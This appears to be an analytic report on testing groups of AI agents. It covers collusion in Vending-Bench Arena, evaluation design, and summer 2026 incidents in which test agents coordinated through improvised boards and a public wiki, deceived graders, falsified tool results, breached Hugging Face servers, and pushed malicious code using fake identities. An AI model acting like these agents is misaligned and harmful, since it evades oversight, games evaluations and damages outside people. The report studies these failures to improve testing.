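Changing a model's settings can affect its score more than moving to a new version. Opus 4.8 did much better at high reasoning effort than at the maximum, where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. Andon Labs suspects that the extra text filled the agent's context, so it had to condense its notes more often and lost information. A low score at one effort level may therefore be due more to the setting than to the model.

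Finally, the agents' stated goal is profit. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's external testers, describes instructions used with Mythos Preview that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Under such instructions, forming a cartel looks like a way to avoid shutdown. As with Anthropic's pricing game, the results show how a model behaves under that pressure, but they are weaker evidence of how it behaves with other goals.

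Agents could also profit without colluding. In June, GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to collude and finished ahead of Fable 5. An agent that makes money honestly is stronger evidence of good conduct than one that stays honest but fails, because the failing agent may not have noticed opportunities to cheat.

### What happened when Anthropic removed some training

Anthropic has linked part of the misconduct to training on business tasks. It left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the model became more honest. If such tasks reward an agent for ending with more money, it can learn that a false quote works even though nobody asked it to lie. It could apply the same lesson when dealing with other agents.

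The change also made the model easier to exploit. Opus 4.8 wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership" sold by a scam supplier. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model became more honest but did worse in adversarial situations, probably because of the missing training. The training therefore seems to have taught agents to detect other people's tricks as well as to use their own.

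This is the best evidence in the series about a cause, because Anthropic changed something on purpose, but it is not a controlled experiment. Opus 4.8 probably differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Its poor results also included mistakes with no obvious link to honesty, such as letting its machine run almost empty and charging well above its rivals for a Coke even after sales had stopped. A model that negotiates badly may also be worse at organising a cartel.

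Fable 5 further complicates the account because it was released soon after Opus 4.8 and behaved worse, though it may not have been trained later. A stronger test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them on business tasks, and run both against the same rivals. The test should measure losses to scams as well as lies, since a developer would want to reduce lying without making the agent easy to scam.

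Anthropic could try to keep the useful part of the training by rewarding an agent for getting a good price only when everything it told the supplier was true. In a simulation this is quite easy to check, because the tester knows whether the rival quote exists. Real suppliers' prices are harder to verify, so an agent might learn to be honest only about facts that somebody can check.

### Groups of agents in system cards

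Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports Anderson's claim that system cards contain almost no multi-agent tests. Its only section headed "Multi-Agent" is in the chapter on capabilities and takes up six of the card's more than 190 pages. The section covers teams of agents answering hard web-search questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, a second benchmark called ProgramBench, and the software that coordinates the agents.

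Those tests measure collective capability under one principal. They can show whether a team of Opus 5 agents finds more answers than a single agent, but not whether agents working for different firms would fix prices or sabotage one another. The card has long chapters on cyber ability, alignment and the model's welfare, but no heading for conflict or collusion between agents, and none for Vending-Bench. A case involving several agents could still appear inside a broader test, such as the automated behavioural audit.

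Earlier cards suggest that Anderson's claim slightly overstates the history. In February, Anthropic had already included multi-agent search among the capability tests for Opus 4.6, and the card for Mythos Preview reported Andon Labs' Arena results. The main point still largely holds, because the Arena is the only one of these tests that made agents compete with one another, and Anthropic did not keep it as a separate section for Opus 5.

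The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has seven points, including cyber capability, resistance to manipulation, alignment and monitoring. None describes a test of how Astra agents behave towards other agents. OpenAI does report a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is useful, but combined results from individual tasks don't show what agents would do if they met. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and make meetings between agents more likely.

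Anderson's claim therefore fits both cards, at least in their main sections. This doesn't show that it holds for the rest of the industry or for later models such as Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Developers also publish some multi-agent tests outside their cards. For example, Anthropic published its study of emerging multi-agent systems three weeks after the Opus 5 card.

The same card shows why results from single-agent tests and from the Arena can differ. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model on the automated audit, while Andon Labs saw it break 11 truces in the Arena. These findings are compatible because the audit covers many situations, most of which give the model nothing to gain from betraying a competitor, while in the Arena it can gain from doing so all year.

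Long runs also make rare behaviour more likely to appear. Anthropic found attempts to get round safety or network restrictions, or to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. A single-player Vending-Bench run contains 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an unwanted act that occurred in exactly 0.01 per cent of messages would appear about once every two to three runs. This calculation can't predict broken truces, which are a different behaviour in a different setting, but it shows how a rate that looks negligible for one response can matter for an agent that works for a year.

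No developer appears to have delayed or restricted a model because of Arena results. Anthropic wrote that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it saw in Opus 4.6 were serious enough to affect its deployment assessment. OpenAI made new alignment evaluations a condition for using Astra internally, but the overview includes no condition about interacting agents. The clearest effect of this kind of testing is on training, where Andon Labs' earlier findings may have contributed a little to the changes in Opus 4.8.

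Timing may be part of the reason. The Arena round for Opus 5 has the same date as the model's system card. A result that arrives on release day can inform the next model, but it is too late to change much in the current one. For the result to influence a release, a developer would have to give testers earlier access and decide beforehand what would count as failure. For example, a model could fail if its agents agreed to fix prices in more than a certain share of runs after being explicitly told to obey the law.

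### Watching agents in public

The AI Village is a less controlled way to observe successive models. Sage, the non-profit behind the website AI Digest, opened it in April 2025. Agents built on models from several developers each have a computer and share a group chat, and the public can watch them. New models join as developers release them. The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000.

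The agents have access to the real internet, so their mistakes can affect real people. In December 2025, Sage asked them to perform acts of kindness. Some emailed thanks to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language. Pike responded angrily in public, and Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. In a test with simulated recipients, the same emails might have received polite replies and been counted as a success.

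The Village is poor at measuring differences between models because its goals change, agents join and leave, and each episode happens only once. A new model that behaves better than an old one may just have had an easier goal or more helpful fellow agents. But like field observation in biology, the Village can turn up behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A researcher could then recreate an episode in a simulation, replace one agent at a time, and measure how often the behaviour recurs.

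Anthropic and *The Wall Street Journal* put one agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. The kiosk began with $1,000, and Futurism reports that purchases including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish ruined it. The chief executive agent failed to prevent these bad decisions, but a single case can't show how often such supervision fails.

### Contests that reward harming rivals

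A contest can create the behaviour it is meant to measure. For example, three agents might each expect to finish the year with $7,000. One of them could organise a joint order that gives everyone another $500, or trick a rival into losing $1,000 without gaining anything itself. If each agent wants to maximise its own balance, the joint order is better. If only the top agents survive, the trick is better, because it moves a rival down the ranking and the joint order leaves the ranking unchanged.

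Andon Labs reports average balances, which would reward the joint order. But the threat of shutting down less profitable agents means that ranking also matters. An agent that harms a rival under those instructions may be following its incentives closely. This is a small example of the selection pressures that Hammond and colleagues list as a risk factor.

Removing the threat would solve only part of the problem. When a rival loses its stock, its customers buy their drinks elsewhere, so the saboteur's own balance still rises. In a cartel, all the sellers can gain while customers pay more. A better contest would report, beside each agent's profit, how much its deception cost rivals, how much it cost suppliers, and how much extra its customers paid because of collusion.

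Subtracting those losses from the score would make misconduct less profitable, but could also encourage agents to hide it. Testers could reduce this risk by inspecting the simulation's complete records instead of relying on the agents' reports. They could also disqualify agents for serious fraud, no matter how much profit the agents made.

Melting Pot suggests another improvement, testing each model both as a lone visitor and in a market made up mostly of its own copies. A model that profits by lying to trusting strangers would gain less when most of the other sellers lied too. But copies may find it unusually easy to fix prices, so their combined profit would be a bad score, and the tester would also need to check what customers paid.

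It is sometimes appropriate for an evaluation to reward harm. ARIA's planned Arena, for example, needs attackers to test how well other agents' security policies hold. Their scores measure skill at attack, not good conduct. The risk of confusing the two is greater in a general business contest, where a developer might train its next agent to copy the winner without checking how the winner made its money.

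## Incidents in which separate test runs influenced one another

Testers normally assume that each run of an agent is independent, so that what happens in one run does not change the chance of anything happening in another. If A is misconduct in one run and B is misconduct in a different run of the same model on the same task, the assumption is that

P(B | A) = P(B).

Suppose a tester runs the café owner's shopping agent 100 times in a simulated shop, and it overspends in ten of the runs. If the runs are independent, the agent probably overspends about 10 per cent of the time. But suppose the first agent to overspend left a note among the shop's customer reviews saying that nobody enforces the budget, and the other nine overspent because they read it. An agent that never saw the note might then hardly ever overspend.

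Testers can measure correlated failures that come only from a shared model by running more copies separately, so these failures are less of a problem here. But if one run's output reaches the next run, extra runs may only add more imitation. Testers usually keep output from passing between runs by giving each agent its own sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the others. In the summer of 2026, it became clear that sandboxes had failed to keep runs apart at both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

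### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

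OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal service and found that they could leave messages in it. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

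The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would also read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Hundreds of them therefore spent days trying to deceive this grader, which OpenAI was not using.

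The agents organised this work quite elaborately. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents invented personal mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. Later, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, they added a way to sign messages. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody had answered.

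Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the rest. One tried to force its environment to restart and never came back, and the others warned against repeating the test. Another agreed to a test that would probably ruin its run after a peer argued that the result would "save hundreds".

The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they hoped it held records showing how the grader worked. On the morning of 11 July, one agent extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server and another posted a way to repeat it. Among the agents using the board at the time, the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. About 700 agents joined the attack in all. The total of 1,200 includes agents that used the board only at other times.

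According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

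Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a group of ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Heavy use by agents then brought the software service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

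Erasing the messages may also have been too late because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. If the model learned that habit, it would keep it after the messages were erased, so one group of runs could still influence a later group that shared no files with it.

### Six days at OpenAI

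Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

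Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was more often to understand the grader than to find solutions or other agents' records. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records, but understanding the grader was the main motive for around 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. The finding corrected a July report by Fortune (2026) that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report still says that they looked to cheat by finding solutions online.

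The best way to prevent this depends on why the agents do it. Hiding the answers more securely would do little to stop agents that are mainly trying to find out how they will be graded, but removing impossible tasks might help a good deal.

The investigators also found that agents influenced one another. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they usually carried on. One noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving as its reasons that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Between three and six agents considered alerting people, but none did. The report describes only one case in which an agent refused to take part at all.

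Agents falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, though Wijk and colleagues saw only small tests of the technique. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified results in the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

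OpenAI agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well the safeguards had worked. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run the research model to test how it would respond if its situation changed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that they disclose any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit considering that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

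The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many were millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

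The most serious gap in the evidence about influence between runs comes from how the transcripts were chosen. OpenAI selected nearly all of them by searching for agents that had used the board or for signs of the intrusion. The collection covers the board's users well, since the investigators estimate that the agents in the collection produced over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But it contains almost nothing about the tens of thousands of other agents, so nobody can tell how an agent with the same task behaved when it never found the board.

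### Accounts that other agents left behind

AISI's runs took place two weeks later and involved no break-out. The institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

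In the worst incident, an agent built on Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says little more than human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

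One agent also left public messages on GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. AISI says that later agents found and used them, which is direct evidence that the runs were not independent. AISI does not say in its summary how many agents used them, or whether any of those agents would have behaved properly without the accounts.

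Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The share of runs with an unsanctioned action was therefore about seven times as high for Mythos 5. But AISI says the actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. If what that agent left behind prompted unsanctioned actions in some of the other runs, the nine runs could be much closer to one independent case than to nine, and the comparison between the models would be correspondingly weak.

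AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that agents wrongly believed they could not solve it within the rules. That doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions behaved in the same way. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, does not settle whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

### Test answers on a German wiki

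On 4 September, researchers who had been searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents reported that thousands of apparent AI agents had been posting to DSEwiki, a dormant German site for programmers. The researchers included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, according to Reuters. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. The number of names is only a rough guide to the number of agents, since agents can use several names or share one.

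The posts shared test answers and ideas for escaping the agents' restricted environment. According to Willison's timeline, the posts began on 24 May and a human moderator removed them on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When pages began to disappear, the agents made backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

The attribution of the DSEwiki posts to OpenAI's agents is fairly firm. The posters described themselves as OpenAI's agents, which is weak evidence on its own because anybody can write that on a public wiki. But OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that OpenAI objects to calling what the agents did "hacking", but OpenAI does not dispute that the agents were its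 own.

A second Reuters report describes traces on at least ten more sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008. By 10 September, nobody had linked the traces on most of these sites to any company, and OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents used outside sites as message boards. Other developers' agents may also have used sites this way.

OpenAI also told Reuters that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The wiki activity overlapped with the period when agents in training were leaving messages on OpenAI's own servers, so a common cause is plausible but not established. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company knew about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it.

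A public site is in some ways worse for testers than a shared server. A developer can erase its own server between tests, but it cannot erase DSEwiki, which other developers' agents can also read. An agent that copied an answer from the wiki could also raise its model's test score without the model being more capable.

### Why so many agents joined in

Anderson raised the main rival explanations for the Hugging Face attack before he had access to the METR and Redwood findings. The group may have made its members behave worse, or agents that were already misbehaving may have found one another. OpenAI trains models to work as sub-agents, which may also have taught them to defer to other agents.

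Strong evidence suggests that the agents on the board were unusual before they got there. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 ((0.93/198)/(0.07/700)). Agents generally found the board while looking for ways to cheat on a task they could not solve. Agents with more reasoning tokens were also more likely to end up there.

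The test setup encouraged this behaviour. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The phrase "already misbehaving" therefore partly describes agents given impossible tasks, large budgets and few instructions about limits.

But this does not explain the events of 11 July. The agents that switched to attacking Hugging Face that day had already been on the board, many of them working on other ways to deceive the grader. Their tasks had not changed, but the board now contained a working method and the news that others were using it. An isolated agent that found the same method might also have used it. In that case, the group influenced the agents by supplying the method, and its example hardly mattered.

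Agents sometimes restrained one another as well. One agent found that it could send emails and asked on the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Bad behaviour may therefore have spread largely because there were so few objections.

OpenAI's own reviews are the main evidence for deference. Its models learn to exchange messages and divide up tasks through an official collaboration tool. During training, some used improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and were rewarded for it. During one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI believes unauthorised communication spread from training with the official tool. In the investigators' transcripts, one agent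 was asked to give up its run and decided that "We should obey collective."

That case is less clear than it looks, because agents that gave up their runs often expected the grader to fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. Among the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, only 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers. Open obedience seems to account for a minority of cases, though agents may defer without writing it down. Mythos 5 agents also cooperated across AISI's runs, which could help clarify the cause. Anderson suggests finding out whether Anthropic trains its models as sub-agents in a similar way. If it does not, this kind of cooperation would need another explanation.

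The explanations can all be partly true. The agents probably came together because they were stuck, the board then gave them the means to do something worse and an example of it, and training may have made them more inclined to follow. The public evidence does not show how much each factor contributed.

An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning agents to work alone or with peers on a board. It would run on a closed network, with a harmless imitation of an outside company for the agents to attack. The agents working alone would need the same technical information as the others, perhaps in an anonymous file, so that any difference came from the presence of peers.

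| Comparison | If the group makes members worse | If misbehaving agents find one another | If training teaches deference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A board of peers or the same information in a file | More attacks with peers | Little difference | More attacks with peers |
| Peers who give orders or peers who only report what they are doing | Reports alone raise the rate | Little difference | Orders raise the rate much more |
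| A model with sub-agent training or the same model without it | Little difference | Little difference | Fewer attacks without it |

The researchers should repeat this with solvable tasks and assign agents to message boards. If agents that could have succeeded honestly still join an attack, then the tendencies of agents that seek out a board do not fully explain the behaviour. The researchers would also need many small boards, because agents that read the same messages do not give independent results, and one board with 1,200 agents is closer to a single observation than to 1,200.

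OpenAI could start with records it already has. Several agents often had exactly the same ExploitGym task, and some of them presumably never found the board. Comparing how far agents went with and without the board would be imperfect, because those that found it may have been more persistent to begin with, but it would fill the largest gap in the investigators' evidence.

### What evaluators have changed

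OpenAI says it is isolating or replacing the shared services that high-risk agents can reach, and placing two separate layers of network control around them. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event, and they are to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but detecting a breach is easier in hindsight, when the designers know what to look for.

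Two of the changes deal directly with influence between runs. OpenAI's new framework will treat unauthorised coordination across runs as one of the signals that trigger escalation, and the company will expand its training and evaluations for interactions between agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, which suggests that it does not expect better security alone to be enough.

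AISI will no longer allow internet access by default in the kind of test that went wrong. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also plans an outside review by METR and is auditing past tests for similar behaviour. Neither AISI nor OpenAI has said it will routinely check, before counting an agent's result, whether the agent has read material from another run. Such a check would take fairly little effort where records are good, since a tester can plant a unique harmless phrase in one run and search for it in the others.

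### Incidents as evidence

An incident can show that something is possible, and can reach a scale that few researchers could afford. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves for days without anybody telling them to. Nobody designed the Hugging Face attack to produce a particular result, and its agents had no instructions to influence others, unlike the agents in several of the experiments on the spread of behaviour.

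An incident has no control group, and nobody set up its conditions to be varied one at a time. Incidents also tend to be discovered only when something draws attention to them. In June, an alert about scanning of OpenAI's internal network led staff to the agents' board. AISI began its inquiry after an unusual data transfer, and the wiki posts went unreported until outsiders searched for them. Cases that drew no attention, including any in which agents found a board and ignored it, are much less likely to appear in a public report.

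The three episodes are also not independent evidence, because two involved OpenAI's agents over overlapping months, and GPT-5.6 Sol appeared both in the attack on Hugging Face and in AISI's runs. A developer could better estimate how often its agents influence one another across runs from a random sample of its ordinary tests, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong. OpenAI says it has already reviewed millions of past runs for misaligned behaviour, so it may be able to publish such an estimate.

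## How far results from a test environment can be trusted

Unlike the Hugging Face attack, a testbed lets researchers set the conditions they study. It is a controlled environment in which they let agents interact and record what the agents do. But agents may behave differently in a real market or office. The degree to which a test result holds in real deployments is its external validity, one of five requirements that Schmidt Sciences sets for testbeds in the 2026 funding call.

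| Requirement | What a testbed should offer | A common obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalable | A realistic number of agents, with varied tools and knowledge | Frontier models cost a lot to run |
| High-fidelity | The behaviour of frontier agents, not a coarse abstraction of it | Long runs with realistic tools leave money for fewer runs |
| Externally valid | A principled account of the conditions under which its results do and do not hold | Deployments change, and companies keep their records private |
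| Safe and secure | A way to study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it | A closed network has no real people or companies in it |
| Reproducible | A common basis for comparing methods | Developers update and retire models |

It is hard to make a test both realistic and safe. In July 2026 AISI gave its agents real internet access, which made the test more realistic but also put a real open-source project at risk. On a closed network the agents could only have tried to deceive simulated maintainers, who might be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

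Publishing a test so that others can reproduce its results can also make it less realistic, because models may recognise it. Anybody can read about Vending-Bench, and Claude Fable 5.2 recalled a paper about it during the test. Models are less likely to recognise a secret test, but outsiders cannot check its results. The Concordia contest scored agents partly on scenarios that the entrants had not seen. A testbed could do the same and publish each hidden scenario after replacing it.

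### Cheaper models as stand-ins

The most expensive conflict is between scale and fidelity. The funders suggest using distilled models, which are small imitations of frontier models, but a researcher can't use just any cheaper model. In Anthropic's codebase dispute, a researcher who used Sonnet 4.6 to predict Mythos 5's behaviour would have expected force or stalemate instead of a truce.

A model distilled from Mythos 5 would probably come closer, but small differences can add up over a long run. If the copy chooses the same action as the original 99 per cent of the time, and each choice is independent, it will match the original on every action in a 200-action run only 13 per cent of the time. Many of the differences won't matter, but the most likely to matter are those that occur when a single choice could change what the group does, such as when an agent is deciding whether to answer an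 offer of a truce.

The copy may also never learn rare behaviour. If the original model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a training set of 2,000 runs will contain about two examples of it.

Researchers can still use cheap agents if they measure the error. They could run 50 market scenarios with both kinds of agent and thousands more with cheap agents alone, then use the 50 pairs to correct the average from the larger set. If r is the correlation between the paired results, and the cheap runs cost almost nothing, the variance of the corrected average is

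1 − r²

times the variance from the 50 frontier runs alone. With r = 0.9, the 50 frontier runs are worth about 260. With r = 0.5, they are worth only 67. The correction applies to the average, so it does little to reveal rare disasters, and researchers would have to repeat the pairing for each new frontier model.

### How many observations a run provides

A test with many agents can look much larger than it is. Because agents in one run tend to fail together, they are not independent observations. Let k be the number of independent runs, m the number of agents in each, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of any two agents in the same run. The effective number of independent observations is

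km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Ten runs of 50 agents with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 20 independent observations (500/25.5), according to the variance formula for correlated failures given earlier. If 20 per cent of the agents broke a rule, a researcher who treated them as 500 independent observations would report a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, when the correct margin is nearer 18 points.

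Adding agents to each run hardly helps, because the effective number of observations can't exceed k/ρ, which is 20 in this example, however large m becomes. Adding runs helps much more. 100 runs of five agents also use 500 agents in total, but they give about 167 effective observations. But groups of five may behave differently from groups of 50, so a researcher studying large groups needs many large runs.

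The formula applies to outcomes that each agent has separately, such as whether it lied. If the whole group has a single outcome, such as the price at which a market settles, ten runs give ten observations whatever the correlation. Both figures also assume that the runs are independent, and the runs at OpenAI and AISI in the summer of 2026 were not. The correlation is hard to estimate from ten runs, so researchers should report results for several plausible values.

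Similar care applies when nothing goes wrong. If a group has zero failures in n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. Anthropic did 120 runs of the codebase dispute for each model. Had none of a model's runs ended in, say, permanent loss of the code, the bound would be about 2.5 per cent. In other words, if the true rate were 2.5 per cent, 120 runs would still all go well about one time in 20. A company that ran such a group 10,000 times could therefore not rule out 250 failures.

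Anthropic would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. If the 120 runs were so correlated that they gave only as much information as 20 independent runs, the bound would rise to about 14 per cent.

### Too many groups to test

All of these figures are for one kind of group. A marketplace contains many, because agents built on different models will meet there. The number of possible groups of four drawn from 10 models, when several agents may use the same model, is

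C(10 + 4 − 1, 4) = C(13, 4) = 715.

Testing each group in three network layouts, with 20 runs each, would take 42,900 runs. If each run lasted four hours and they were done one at a time, the work would take nearly 20 years.

Even 715 groups is too low a count if an agent's position matters. It is right when all four agents can talk to one another, because their positions are alike. In a star, where three agents talk only to a fourth in the centre, there are 10 choices for the centre and 220 for the other three, which makes 2,200 groups. A one-way chain has 10,000 groups. Testing all three layouts would take 258,300 runs.

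Researchers therefore have to choose a sample, and the best choice depends on what they want to know:

- A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate but can miss a few dangerous groups. If seven of the 715 groups are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 65 per cent chance of including any of them.
- A pairwise sample puts every two models together at least once, as software testers do with settings that might clash. Nine well-chosen groups of four are enough for 10 models, or 540 runs with the same layouts and repetitions. It can miss a failure that needs three particular models.
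- A sample weighted by use concentrates on common meetings. If three models run 90 per cent of agents and agents meet at random, 15 groups account for about 66 per cent of all meetings of four.
- An adaptive search tests more groups like those that have already failed. It is good at finding failures, but the share of failures it finds says little about how common they are.

A sensible plan would use weighted sampling to estimate the harm people are likely to face, and an adaptive search to find the worst cases. Researchers should report the two sets of results separately, because mixing them would make failures look more common than they are.

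Each new model adds more groups to test. An eleventh would add 286 groups of four, or 17,160 runs under the original plan. A smaller first check could borrow from Melting Pot, which tests agents both as lone visitors and as the majority. Researchers could test four copies of the new model together. Then, for each older model, they could test one copy of the new model with three agents built on the older one, and three copies with one such agent. That makes 21 groups and 1,260 runs.

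Researchers would also need a fixed set of older models to compare releases fairly, which Vending-Bench Arena has lacked. But a fixed set gradually stops resembling the market, and developers may withdraw the models in it. Researchers could address this by replacing one model at a time and testing both the old and new sets at each change.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

When a multi-agent system fails, its developer needs to know what to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made this measurable in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failures from 127 systems trying to answer questions with tools such as web browsers. They call an agent's action a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several actions qualify, they choose the earliest.

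Three experts spent 84 hours finding these errors, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled disagreements by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same errors. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent that made the error when shown the whole log at once. It was right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. It was best at naming the step where the error occurred when shown the log one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2 per cent of the time, barely better than the roughly 12 per cent for random guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero.

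The methods were more useful for finding patterns. Across all the failures of one hand-built system, each method correctly identified which agent made the most decisive errors. This may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, though not for a court deciding who caused a single failure.

Some later methods reconstruct how information moves through the log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure in which one agent retrieves a correct ranking of films at step 12, a second agent leaves out the film in tenth place when comparing this ranking with another at step 16, and the group gives a wrong count at step 19. The method builds a graph of which steps used which earlier results, follows the wrong count back through it, and identifies step 16 as the source of the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent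 Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also traces errors this way and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.

Another approach is to give the investigator better records. Zhang and colleagues' logs of failures contain what agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21 per cent of those failures a developer could not reliably find the cause from the log. They built a new set of 220 failures with complete records and software for rerunning the systems.

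| Method | Failures tested | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | 184 natural failures | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 220 natural failures | 65.9 | 30.3 |
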